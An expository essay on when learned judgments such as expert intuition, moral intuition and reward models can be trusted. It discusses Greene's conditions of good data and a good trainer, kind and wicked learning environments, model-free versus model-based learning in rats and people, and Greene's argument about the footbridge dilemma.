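# Good data and good trainers: when learned judgments are reliable

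## When can a learned judgment be trusted?

A learned evaluator is anything that has learned, from examples and feedback, to judge cases as better or worse. Human intuition is a familiar example. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care who could identify infants developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers first asked the nurses how they did it, they could not say. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) mentions a "smart" camera that adjusts its automatic settings according to which photographs its owner keeps and which she deletes. After enough deletions, the settings reflect a standard for good pictures that nobody wrote down. Reward models, the neural networks that score an AI system's outputs during training, are also learned evaluators.

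The training cases are those on which the evaluator received feedback, such as the infants whose illness or recovery the nurse has already seen, or the photographs the owner has already sorted. The target cases are those it has to judge afterwards. The evaluator's own confidence is little help in determining when success on the training cases carries over to the target cases. After several years of studying when professional intuition deserves trust, Kahneman and Klein concluded that people have no inner marker that separates a correct intuition from a faulty one. Evidence that a judgment is reliable therefore has to come from how the evaluator learned.

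### Good data and a good trainer

Greene's argument concerns human moral intuition, but he states its central claim for intuitive responses in general. Learning a good intuitive response requires "(at least) two things". The first is good data, by which he means "a sufficiently representative set of cases from which to learn". The second is a good trainer, a mechanism that provides "evaluative feedback that is aligned with the values" of the final judges of the results, whom Greene calls "the ultimate evaluators, whoever we happen to be". The trainer can be a human teacher, a social group that rewards and punishes its members, or the brain's own reward signal. Greene writes that if a learning process lacks either good data or a good trainer, the intuitions it produces will be unreliable.

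This wording makes the conditions necessary but not jointly sufficient, and "at least" allows for others. The claim also covers inherited responses, because Greene counts genetic and cultural inheritance as learning on a longer timescale. An animal with an inborn fear of its predators has benefited from the trial and error of its ancestors. An instinct can therefore go wrong for the same reasons as a habit, either because the cases that shaped it differ from present ones or because natural selection favored something that the final judges do not value.

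Whether training cases are representative depends on the problems that the learner hopes to solve later. In Greene's example, someone who has learned to fish in the Caribbean may be ready for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. The two seas are alike in the respects that matter for catching fish, and a frozen lake resembles neither. Experience with different cases can even mislead. A few of the cues that the neonatal nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with long and excellent experience on an adult ward would misread them.

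Whether feedback is good depends on the goals of the final judges. Greene notes that meeting a broad range of fish is not enough, because the instructor also has to know which fish are worth catching and tell her trainees. One operation wants fish that taste good, another wants fish that sell, and others care about preserving the stock or about the challenge of reeling the fish in. An apprentice whose skipper praised every heavy, marketable catch has been trained well for commercial fishing but badly for sport fishing in the same waters. Greene takes no stand here on which goal is correct. "Reliable" therefore means reliable by the standards of whoever ends up judging, and an evaluator that stays the same can become unreliable when the judges change.

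The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Suppose the camera's owner photographs her family indoors and deletes every picture that shows wrinkles. The camera will probably expose badly on a ski slope, but a season of keeping and deleting snow pictures should fix that. Now suppose she lends it to an insurance assessor, who wants every scratch to be visible. The assessor would have to sort the pictures, because more sorting by the owner would reinforce the fault, however many scratched cars she photographed.

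### Two accounts from the study of expertise

Greene presents his position as close to the one Kahneman and Klein had reached eight years earlier. The two psychologists came from opposed camps and expected to disagree about intuition. Kahneman worked in the tradition that studies errors of judgment. When he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces, he felt sure he could predict how they would perform, but the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had negligible predictive value. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single course of action and needed no other. Despite these different backgrounds, they agreed on two necessary conditions for genuine skill.

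Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting a learned judgment. The first is a high-validity environment, meaning one with stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through prolonged practice and rapid, clear feedback. Poker has high validity despite the luck involved, because a skilled player gets better at finding favourable bets even though some of them lose. Share prices don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict how a stock will do, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein therefore see more reason to trust an experienced nurse's judgment about an infant than a trader's judgment about a stock.

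Kahneman and Klein's requirement of an opportunity to learn covers much of what Greene means by good data. Firefighters with years of experience had still had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when a fire follows unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structure. Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise", in which a professional has real skill at some tasks and little at neighbouring ones. For example, auditors who handle accounts receivable well may do much less well with signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that thousands of hours of city driving do not prepare anyone for professional formula racing. In each example, people have plenty of experience, but it is too different from the target cases, as with the angler in Manitoba.

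Greene's two conditions, good data and a good trainer, do not include predictability. A trader may have watched thousands of market days much like the ones to come, with profit and loss as her feedback, and profit may be just what her clients care about. Both conditions then look satisfied, yet she still does not become skilled at picking stocks, because the public cues contain so little to learn. This does not contradict Greene, who claimed only that his conditions were necessary and who quotes Kahneman and Klein's conclusion with approval. But someone who checks only the data and the trainer can end up trusting an evaluator whose task was impossible.

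Kahneman and Klein also set stricter requirements for feedback than Greene does. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, rare and ambiguous. The confidence they gain on short-term tasks then extends to long-term ones. Greene's definition of a good trainer doesn't mention the speed or clarity of feedback, although feedback can hardly align anyone's judgment if it never arrives.

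The best-known terms for this subject are the psychologist Robin Hogarth's "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. One of his examples, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each intuition by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. He infected them, so his predictions came true and he grew more confident in his intuitions. In Greene's terms, one can call the physician's data bad because he touched every patient he suspected, so he never saw what happened to suspected patients he left alone.

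Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, recast the distinction as a relation between a learning setting, where people acquire information, and a target setting, where they apply it in predictions or choices. In a kind environment the information in the two settings closely matches, and in a wicked one it doesn't. Hogarth and colleagues hold that accurate inference requires a close match. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, lists the possible mismatches from the paper. The learning information can be a subset or a superset of the target information, partly overlap with it, or be unrelated to it. For someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean, ice fishing would be a partial overlap, since knots and patience carry over but much else does not.

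This account is closer than the other to Greene's first condition. Like representativeness, a match between settings is a relation between training and target, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the training alone. Hogarth and colleagues also use the distinction between kind and wicked environments to assign blame. If a judgment fails in a kind environment, the fault lies with the person, who may, for instance, have combined the information badly. In a wicked environment, the task can explain the error even when the person reasoned well. Brooker applies this to the Chernobyl disaster and to Anatoly Dyatlov's question to the International Atomic Energy Agency about how the operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. On Brooker's reading, even flawless use of their experience would not have led the operators to the right conclusions about the reactor's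 safety. People seldom notice that they are in such a position, and Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, trace many errors of inference to the tacit assumption that the two settings match.

Neither account makes the trainer's values a separate condition. Kahneman and Klein want feedback to be rapid and unequivocal. Hogarth and colleagues recall that in Hogarth's original version of the kind environment, feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly tied to the judgments that led to the outcome. These conditions require true information about what happened, but feedback can meet all of them and still reward the wrong thing. The commercial skipper weighs each fish correctly and announces its price at once, the fish respond to the same cues from one year to the next, and the apprentice goes on to work the same waters. The environment is valid and,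 by ordinary standards, kind. But if the apprentice's new employer wants to protect the large breeding fish, the apprentice has learned to catch the wrong ones.

Kahneman and Klein's article does bring in values when it defines an expert. In the field studies Klein drew on, researchers mostly identified experts by their peers' judgment, and a fire captain's peers considered how much damage occurred before the fire was under control as well as whether the crew put it out. So colleagues already broadly agree on the standard of success before anyone asks whether the captain's intuitions are skilled. That is reasonable in firefighting or neonatal medicine, where hardly anyone disputes that survival is better than death. One could also stretch the two-settings account to cover values by counting the worth of each outcome as another element that has to match. Greene makes this requirement explicit,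 with good reason, since people often dispute the standard of success in the field he was writing about.

### The dispute over moral intuition

Greene developed the two conditions in response to the philosopher Peter Railton. Psychologists had traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic, "button-pushing" responses of the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings. Several writers, including Greene, had questioned the authority of those intuitions on that basis. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, objected that this picture of the affective system did not fit the neuroscience. He took brain research to suggest a flexible learning system that builds and updates a many-sided map of what is good and bad in a situation and uses it to guide action. On this view, an intuition can reflect a great deal of experience that the person cannot put into words.

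Railton's main illustration, as Greene retells it, is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, yet she increasingly feels, without knowing why, that she is failing to reach the jury. Eventually she drops her detached, meticulous style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of dealing with people, and was neither a reflex nor a conclusion from the observable facts. Railton similarly defends a reaction that others had treated as unreasoning. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had asked people about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, use several forms of birth control and come to no harm. Most people condemn the pair but struggle to justify it. Railton replies that the siblings were risking serious damage to their relationship, and that people may be responding to this risk even though they cannot articulate it.

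Greene accepts most of this. He agrees that intuitions can be smart and that learning plays a dominant part in forming them, and he has moved away from his earlier suggestion that an innate, specialised response lies behind some of them. The lawyer's success does not surprise him, because a lifetime of social dealings and years in court gave her representative cases and suitable feedback. Railton had already conceded that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic", and that if the experience behind them is impoverished, unrepresentative or biased, the responses will be too. Greene calls the remaining disagreement one of emphasis, because he thinks Railton treats this limit as a caveat when it should be the main point.

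The emphasis depends on which cases a philosopher has in mind. Greene thinks moral intuitions do fairly well in everyday dealings within a group. But he wants moral philosophy to resolve the questions on which people disagree or feel torn, an aim he says he assumes without defending. A philosopher who wanted mainly to describe and organise the morality people already share could accept both of his conditions and remain as optimistic as Railton. Greene argues that the trainer is the weak point on contested public questions, because a person's own group supplies much of the feedback, and that the data is the weak point on the unusual, often hypothetical questions of moral theory.

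Those hypothetical questions matter because philosophers use them to choose between moral theories. Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right ultimately depends only on its consequences. Deontology is the view that duties and prohibitions matter in their own right, so the right action is sometimes not the one with the best consequences. Philosophers distinguish these theories with a pair of invented dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can save them by hitting a switch that diverts the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him.

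The same number of lives is at stake in both cases, but people from many cultures tend to judge that pushing the man is worse than hitting the switch, and very few can coherently justify the difference. Many philosophers take the reaction to the footbridge case as evidence against consequentialism, since a theory that tells the bystander to push seems to them deeply flawed. Greene, who defends consequentialism, doubts that the reaction is good evidence against it. People learned their aversion to such violence in a world where it reliably does harm, but in the footbridge case it produces the best available outcome by stipulation.

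The quality of the learning mechanism alone cannot justify Railton's optimism. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a later article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, objects that even sophisticated moral learning does not entitle philosophers to rely on their intuitions without giving reasons to trust them. But the mechanism still affects how well an intuition applies to cases unlike those it was learned from. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that people acquire moral understanding by building causal and evaluative models of the world, partly by simulating what others experience, and that this understanding can be substantially independent of their community's norms. A learner with such a model could in principle work out that a new case differs from the old ones, or that the group's rewards were misplaced. Greene's pessimism rests on a different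 account, in which many moral intuitions come from model-free learning, which attaches value directly to actions according to past reward.

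## Why does a learned evaluator keep the limits of its training?

Computer scientists contrast model-free learning with model-based learning. A model-based learner builds a causal picture of the world, then chooses by working out where each action would lead and how good that outcome would be. Greene uses the distinction to explain why an intuition can draw on a great deal of experience and still lead to a bad choice. The two kinds of learner often choose the same action, so the difference between them shows only when the world or the learner's needs change.

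### What a model-free learner keeps

Take a rat that gets food by pressing a lever. A model-free rat needs only one number for this action, V, which represents how good pressing has been. After each press, V changes by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward that followed the press, say 1 for food the rat wants and 0 for anything worthless. The difference r − V is the prediction error, the amount by which the result was better or worse than expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into the new value.

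Suppose V starts at 0 and α is 0.2. Each rewarded press closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1, so V rises to 0.2 after the first press, 0.36 after the second and about 0.49 after the third. After n rewarded presses V equals 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.99 after twenty. If the food then becomes worthless, V stays at 0.99 until the rat presses again, because the rule changes V only after a press. Each unrewarded press then reduces V by a fifth, to 0.79, 0.63, 0.51 and 0.40, so V takes four presses to fall below one half.

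The rule keeps only a running average, so a V of 0.99 doesn't record what the reward was, why the rat wanted it or how the lever produced it. When one of those things changes, the rat can't work out whether pressing still makes sense and has to press to find out. A model-free evaluator keeps the limits of its training because only further training can change its values.

A model-based rat separately stores the chance p that pressing a lever produces food and the current worth u of food. It multiplies them when it has to choose. If the rat has just eaten its fill, u drops to zero, so the value of pressing, p × u, also drops to zero before the rat touches the lever again.

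Model-free learning can also produce long sequences of actions. In Greene's example, a rat finds cheese after turning right out of a red room, so the right turn gains value. Later the rat enters the red room by turning left out of a blue one. The left turn doesn't lead directly to cheese, but the rat treats reaching the red room as a reward, so the left turn gains value too. Computer scientists call this temporal difference learning, in which the value of the next action takes the place of the missing reward. By repeating this process, the rat learns to get through a maze by following a feeling at each junction, without knowing where it is going.

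Such a chain is slow to undo. Suppose both turns have reached a value of 0.99 and somebody removes the cheese. On the next run, the left turn still leads to a room with a high value, so only the right turn loses value. With α at 0.2, the right turn falls to about 0.40 after four runs without cheese, while the left turn is still at about 0.81. The rat therefore still expects a lot from the left turn after it has learned to expect much less from the right turn that follows.

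In return, model-free learning needs less computation. A rat that planned its way through ten junctions with three exits each would have 59,049 routes to compare, whereas a model-free rat compares three numbers at each junction. Greene adds that every step in building, storing and searching a causal model is another chance to make a mistake. Where conditions stay the same, the model-based learner may do worse through "over thinking", so he regards neither method as better in itself.

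### Three rats

Greene uses three examples of rats to show how a learned value can go wrong. In one, the cheese was always at the end of the same route during training but has since moved, so the training cases are no longer representative of the target case. A model-free rat may have to start learning again, hindered by its old habits. A model-based rat may also go to the old place once, but after discovering the change it can update one entry on its map and plan a new route.

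The sated rat has a different problem. The lever still delivers the same food, so the training cases represent the target case perfectly. The feedback was also right when the rat received it, because a hungry rat does well to value food. But the rat's values have changed now that it is full. In terms of Greene's two conditions, the problem is with the trainer, because the hungry rat that supplied the feedback valued food more than the full rat that is the final judge.

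The remaining rat has a favourite food that contains a slow poison. The rat cannot detect the poison, which builds up in its body and eventually kills it. Neither the world nor the rat's needs have changed since training began. The feedback was wrong from the first mouthful, because the rat's brain registered something very bad for it as very good, and eating more of the food only strengthens the mistake.

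A causal model does not protect the rat from this mistake. If the model links the food to a delicious meal and contains nothing about poison, planning will take the rat to the food more efficiently. Greene still thinks the model-based rat is closer to a solution, because its model could include the missing consequence. If the rat understood English, someone could explain that the food would kill it. Explaining this to a model-free rat would be useless. Someone would have to put something nauseating in the food until the rat learned to assign a lower value to eating it.

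That fix assumes that the rat already minds dying. Greene describes the consequences as ones "that the rat would regard as very, very bad". If the rat judged outcomes by taste alone, it would still eat, even if a complete model let it foresee its death. Better information corrects a mistaken belief about consequences, but it corrects the choice only if the learner has some source of value besides the faulty reward signal.

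### Testing whether a rat has a reason

The example of the sated rat comes from real experiments. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed and Greene cites from a 1981 paper. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the food less valuable to the rats, either by letting them eat as much as they like or by making them feel ill after eating it. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

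Withholding the pellets prevents the rats from learning anything new about the food during the test. If a rat received a pellet, it could discover from the first bite that it no longer wanted the food, and then even a model-free value would start to fall. A rat made ill by the food has never had a lever press bring it food it disliked. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant. It could not do this with only a single stored value for pressing.

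After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food than for food that has kept its value, so their pressing depends on what they expect to get. After extensive training, they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Greene quotes a description of the same effect, citing 1995 work by Dickinson and colleagues, in which rats fed until they lost interest in food went back to pressing "under some conditions". Under other conditions, rats behaved as a model-based learner would. One animal can learn in both ways, and practice seems to make it rely more on habit.

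### Do people learn morality this way?

The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed in 2013 that the same distinction explains conflicts in moral judgment. On their view, model-free learning gives people an aversion to certain kinds of action, such as pushing someone, because those actions have usually led to distress and punishment. Model-based learning lets people compare expected outcomes, such as the number of lives lost. Greene adopts this proposal. On his account, people can override the aversion but cannot make it disappear, and it remains one of the things they weigh however long they deliberate. If the aversion is strong and misplaced, even careful deliberation may lead to a judgment close to the one the aversion alone would produce.

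*Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) describes an experiment by Cushman, Gray, Gaffey and Mendes (2012) in which participants pretended to perform harmful actions, such as smacking a baby doll against a table or pointing a fake gun at the experimenter. Their blood vessels narrowed, a bodily sign of aversion, even though they knew that nobody would be harmed. Performing the actions was also more aversive than watching someone else perform them. If participants had been reacting only to the thought of the usual result, watching should have upset them about as much. The difference suggests that some of the aversion attaches to doing the action.

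Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) looked for a connection between this aversion and moral judgment. They measured separately how much people disliked harmless versions of harmful actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how much they disliked harmful outcomes, such as seeing a footballer break a leg. Aversion to the actions predicted refusal to sacrifice one person for several in moral dilemmas, but aversion to the outcomes did not. Ayars points out that this is only a correlation. Firmly accepting a rule against killing may lead people both to condemn the sacrifice and to dislike miming a stabbing.

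### Learning to avoid harm

Experiments that observe people while they learn provide more direct evidence. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) used a two-step task to separate the two kinds of learning. Participants chose between two images. Each image led to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other image's zone the rest of the time. In the zone, participants chose between two more pictures, which led to either a shock or no shock. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others. At the end, the researchers delivered a tenth of the accumulated shocks.

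The two kinds of learner respond differently to rare transitions. Suppose a participant picks the left image, lands by chance in the zone that usually follows the right image, and avoids a shock. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick the left image again, since that choice turned out well. A model-based learner becomes more likely to pick the right image, since it leads to the safe zone more often. Researchers can therefore infer how much of each kind of learning people use from whether they repeat their previous choice.

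The 36 participants in the final analysis made 9,792 choices and showed both kinds of learning, but they were more model-free when the shocks were for someone else. In the best-fitting model, the weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when people protected themselves and 0.45 when they protected the stranger. The difference arose mainly because people were quicker to abandon a choice after it had led to a shock for the stranger, whether or not the transition was rare. In a separate analysis of staying and switching, Lockwood and colleagues found no sign that people were less model-based for others, and response times did not differ, so carelessness about the stranger is an unlikely explanation.

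This is good evidence that the prospect of harming someone affects how people learn, though the sample was small and the difference modest. It is weaker evidence about moral intuition, because picking one abstract image over another involves no moral conflict. The measure is also open to dispute, because Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge recent evidence that behaviour can look model-free when people are using a causal model of the task that differs from the one the researchers assume.

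*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant made choices in 13 realistic dilemmas where a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. They saw the outcome of each choice before the next dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. For one group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly. For the other, the reverse was true.

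Participants shifted toward whichever strategy succeeded. In the first experiment, when cost-benefit choices succeeded, the share of participants making them rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. When following rules succeeded, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The dilemmas covered different situations, and the cost-benefit option sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant holding back, so participants could not have adapted just by learning to say yes or no. From models of the choices, the researchers inferred that many participants had learned how far to trust a whole strategy, which they call metacognitive learning. The change carried over to real donation decisions and, in the last experiment, to what participants believed was a separate study by other researchers.

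These results widen Greene's concern, because the mistake need not involve an aversion to any particular action. People can become too confident in moral rules, or in calculating consequences, after a run of cases in which that approach happened to work. The experimenters had fixed the outcomes so that one way of deciding always succeeded, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. A participant who gave money differently as a result was applying a lesson from unrepresentative cases. The learner is also partly the trainer, since Maier and colleagues treat a person's own moral evaluation of each decision as the reward signal.

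The 13-dilemma design was poorly suited to showing whether this learning was model-free or model-based. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, therefore built a moral dilemma into the two-step task. In each of 125 trials, a runaway wagon carrying pathogens and explosives approached a junction. Participants could send it towards a reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills about 2% of its victims. Or they could send it down a closed track, against the railway's orders, where it would probably kill a colleague. Choosing the reservoir followed the rules but risked more deaths. On 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the other way. Either destination could turn out well or badly.

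The model-free part of their analysis uses the same update rule as the lever example, with a reward of 1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. Suppose all values start at 0, α is 0.2, and a participant chooses the closed track, but an error sends the wagon to the reservoir, where it harms nobody. Model-free learning raises the value of choosing the closed track to 0.2. Model-based learning raises the value of the wagon's reaching the reservoir to 0.2. Choosing the reservoir gets the wagon there 70% of the time, so that option is now worth 0.14, against 0.06 for the closed track. After the same event, a model-free learner is therefore more likely to choose the closed track again, while a model-based learner is more likely to switch to the reservoir.

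The 130 participants in the final sample showed signs of both model-free and model-based learning. When the wagon had gone where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the outcome made no detectable difference (88.6% if it was good and 88.7% if it was bad). Purely model-free learners would have shown the same gap in both situations, and purely model-based learners would have shown the reverse gap after an error. Tahmasebi and colleagues estimated the average weight of model-based learning at 45%, with large differences between people.

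Those effects are small, and people mostly repeated their previous choice whatever had happened. Every trial posed the same dilemma, so participants may have learned about a particular track, or even a particular key, rather than a way of making moral decisions. The authors acknowledge that their data cannot entirely rule this out. Still, results from two versions of the task, one with real shocks to a stranger and one with an imagined moral conflict, suggest that moral learning mixes the two kinds of learning and is not wholly model-free.

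### Three objections from Ayars

None of these experiments shows whether model-free learning makes people judge an action to be wrong. Ayars doubts that it is enough, because people dislike many actions without condemning them. She imagines Sam, who walks into an armed robbery at his usual coffee shop. The prediction error is enormous, and Sam may never want to enter a coffee shop again, but he will not think that other customers are acting immorally. Similarly, the participants who smacked a doll against a table presumably did not think they had done wrong. Ayars suggests that people must also recognise a broken moral rule before they condemn an action they are averse to.

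She allows that aversion may still be part of the cause, with the rule identifying the action as wrong and the feeling giving the rule its force. This would make Cushman's theory less simple, because it was meant to work without mental representations of moral rules. It is less of a problem for Greene, who needs the aversion only to influence moral judgment, since a partial cause can still distort a judgment. But if the judgment depends mostly on the rule, a critic has to examine how people acquired the rule and what justifies it, as well as where the feeling came from.

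Ayars also argues that if the aversion comes from experience, people with different experiences should make different judgments. But about 90% of people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, and children as young as three also condemn it. Boys use and watch more physical violence than girls, but an online study of 8,778 people found that men were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept sacrificing one person for several. Exposure to violence varies with culture and education, but judgments don't seem to vary much with either. People also object just as much when the bystander pushes with a long pole, even though that is an unfamiliar way to hurt someone.

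The update rule partly answers this objection, because learned values level off. With α at 0.2 and consistently bad outcomes, ten experiences take an action 89% of the way to its final value, and a thousand more add little. People who have seen a few shoves could therefore feel much the same about shoving as people who have seen hundreds. Ayars considers the similar reply that a little unavoidable exposure is enough, and notes that it needs evidence. The reply also doesn't cover children for whom shoving often had good results, since their average outcome would be different. The researchers she cites compared broad groups. A much better test would be to measure individuals' histories of violence and see whether those histories predict their moral judgments.

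Someone might instead answer that the aversion is largely inborn. Ayars observes that they would then be giving up the claim that individual reinforcement explains it. Greene could accept this answer more easily than Cushman could, because Greene's two conditions also cover inherited responses.

Ayars's remaining objection concerns intention. People judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a foreseen side effect. Cushman argues that this is because choosing "harm a person" as a step in a plan has usually turned out badly, whereas choosing "divert a train" has not. Ayars replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a person who diverts a train towards a worker also knows that the worker will die. Cushman would need to explain why intended harm should have a worse history than harm knowingly caused as a side effect, given that the victim dies in both cases.

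Parents and courts may punish intended harm more severely than harm caused as a side effect, but Ayars doubts that the difference is large enough in ordinary life to teach people to judge the two differently. A child who pulls a toy from a crowded shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, can expect a scolding even though breaking things was not the aim. Model-free learning may also attach values to goals and ignore side effects. Experiments by Cushman and Morris (2015) showed people learning values for choices with a shared goal. Ayars objects that the goal was also the outcome participants foresaw, so the results cannot show that the learning leaves out side effects. Of her three objections, this one bears most directly on Greene, who writes in a footnote that blindness to side effects is probably a general feature of the model-free system.

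### The trouble with inducing habits in people

Long practice made the rats' responses insensitive to their results, but researchers have had difficulty showing the same effect in people, even for simple actions. De Wit and colleagues reviewed the field and found one published experiment in which more training had made healthy people more habitual. After eating their fill of one snack, people who had practised earning snacks for three days were more likely to keep responding for it than people who had practised for one day.

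De Wit and colleagues then reported five failures, two of them attempts to repeat that experiment. In another of the five, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. If practice creates habits, the group with more training should have kept pressing the useless pedal more often. It did not. A version with loud noises and a task with symbolic rewards also failed to produce the effect. The groups were larger than the original result suggested they needed to be, so small samples are not an obvious explanation.

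Later work has not resolved the difficulty. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also reports no effect of repetition on habitual responding, and suggests that measurable habits may take weeks or months to form. It notes that even the effect in animals does not always replicate. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also found no evidence of habits using a test in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it. Some of the apparent successes are open to doubt as well. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if a procedure doesn't make the reward unattractive enough, people may keep responding because they still want it, and researchers can mistake this goal-directed action for a habit.

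These failures weaken the analogy with rats, but they do not show that people lack model-free learning. No experiment has yet reliably shown repetition alone turning a healthy person's reasoned choice, let alone a moral one, into a fixed response. But a few days of pressing pedals is a poor substitute for a childhood of learning not to hurt others, and the two-step tasks measure how people respond to recent outcomes, which is different from how rigid an action becomes after long practice.

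### If moral intuition is only partly model-free

In his fifth footnote, Greene grants that some intuitions rely on causal models. Rats and people use mental maps to find their way without deliberate reasoning, and people may understand sentences and predict how objects move by using models they are unaware of. Some moral intuitions could work the same way, and these would escape some of the limits of model-free learning.

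Greene nevertheless expects them to have similar limits, because people cannot inspect or adjust an unconscious model at will. In his example from grammar, if a new sentence structure suddenly became desirable, it would still sound wrong, even to people who fully accepted the change. Revising that reaction would be much harder than taking a different road after learning that an event had moved. Greene says he is sympathetic to the view that the important contrast is between fast and slow thinking. He keeps the model-free account because some moral judgments seem to have its precise signatures, which would allow a more exact diagnosis of where they go wrong.

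That exact diagnosis is the part of his argument most vulnerable to Ayars's objections and to the mixed results of the two-step tasks. If moral intuitions were wholly model-free, we could predict that they would respond to an action's usual results and miss what is different about the present case. That prediction is less certain if they draw partly on causal models. Someone who has never met a situation like the present one may still judge it well by combining things learned separately, as the moderately trained rat did when it stopped working for food that had made it ill. Railton's optimism may therefore be more justified than Greene's example of the three rats suggests.

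Greene's two conditions do not depend on the learning mechanism. A rat with an accurate map of one maze will go wrong in another, and a rat whose model omits the poison will eat it. The same is true of the model-based moral learning that Maier and colleagues describe, in which a person estimates how likely each strategy is to turn out well. Someone with no initial opinion about moral rules can be represented as starting with one imagined success and one imagined failure. After five real successes in a row, they would estimate the chance that rules will work next time at six in seven, or about 86%. That estimate is right for cases like the first five, but it would be the same even if the next case were of a different kind.

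The claim that intuitions do not adjust when they are used also partly holds. Participants who pointed fake guns in the 2012 experiment knew the guns were fake, but their bodies still reacted. This is the kind of inflexibility Greene describes, whether it came from a stored value for the action or from an unconscious model. But the reaction was bodily, and there is no reason to think it led participants to judge that the pretence was morally wrong.

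## Are intuitions about unusual cases trained on the wrong data?

Moral philosophers often test a theory by working out what it implies about an invented case and asking whether they can accept the implication. If they can't, they may revise the theory or decide that they misjudged the case, and they continue until the theory and their judgments are consistent. The political philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. Greene regards it as perhaps inevitable, but he wants philosophers to also take into account the psychological processes that produce their judgments and principles. He calls this "double-wide" reflective equilibrium. A judgment that came from a process working outside its training would then count for less, however strongly people felt it.

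The change may be smaller than the name suggests. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, mentions the philosopher Folke Tersman's argument that "wide" reflective equilibrium can already take account of evidence that some intuitions are unreliable. It is harder to show that a particular intuition is unreliable, as Greene tries to do for the aversion to pushing the man off the footbridge.

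### The argument in steps

Greene's argument has six steps:

1. An intuition about a target case is reliable only if its training cases represent that case.
2. The aversion to violence comes from training cases in which violence usually did harm.
3. In the footbridge case, by stipulation, violence has the best available consequences.
4. The training cases therefore differ from the footbridge case in a respect that matters.
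5. So the aversion is not a reliable guide to whether pushing the man is wrong.
6. So the aversion is weak evidence against consequentialism, which implies that the bystander should push.

Greene thinks the aversion to violence serves people well in ordinary life, where they acquire it, but gives "the right answers to the wrong questions" when philosophers apply it to a world in which violence helps. The evidence that individuals learn this aversion is incomplete, but step 2 also allows for experience inherited from ancestors or culture.

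Greene adds that consequentialism is especially exposed to this kind of test. For any action that feels terrible because it usually does harm, a critic can invent a world in which it does good, and consequentialism then clearly implies that the action is right. A follower of Kant who condemns lying can look for a subtler reading of the principle when a lie would save someone from a murderer. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, is vague enough to avoid implying that anything nasty is right. Greene's description is fair, but the test is unfair to consequentialism only if people's reactions to the invented cases are misleading. If those reactions are accurate, consequentialism's precision has only made it easier to refute.

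### The philosopher rats

Greene illustrates the charge with the earlier example of the rat that has eaten its fill and keeps pressing the lever, leaving a pile of unwanted pellets on the floor. He imagines three such rats with an interest in philosophy, who are caricatures of Kant, Aristotle and the utilitarian John Stuart Mill. The Kantian rat says that he presses out of duty and tries to derive a "rat-a-gorical imperative" from "principles of pure rodent reason". The Aristotelian rat says that a rat who could sit unmoved before such a lever would lack virtue. The utilitarian rat notices that pressing does nobody any good. She still feels that she must press the lever, and she knows that such feelings are usually worth heeding, but she decides that this one is probably misleading her and stops.

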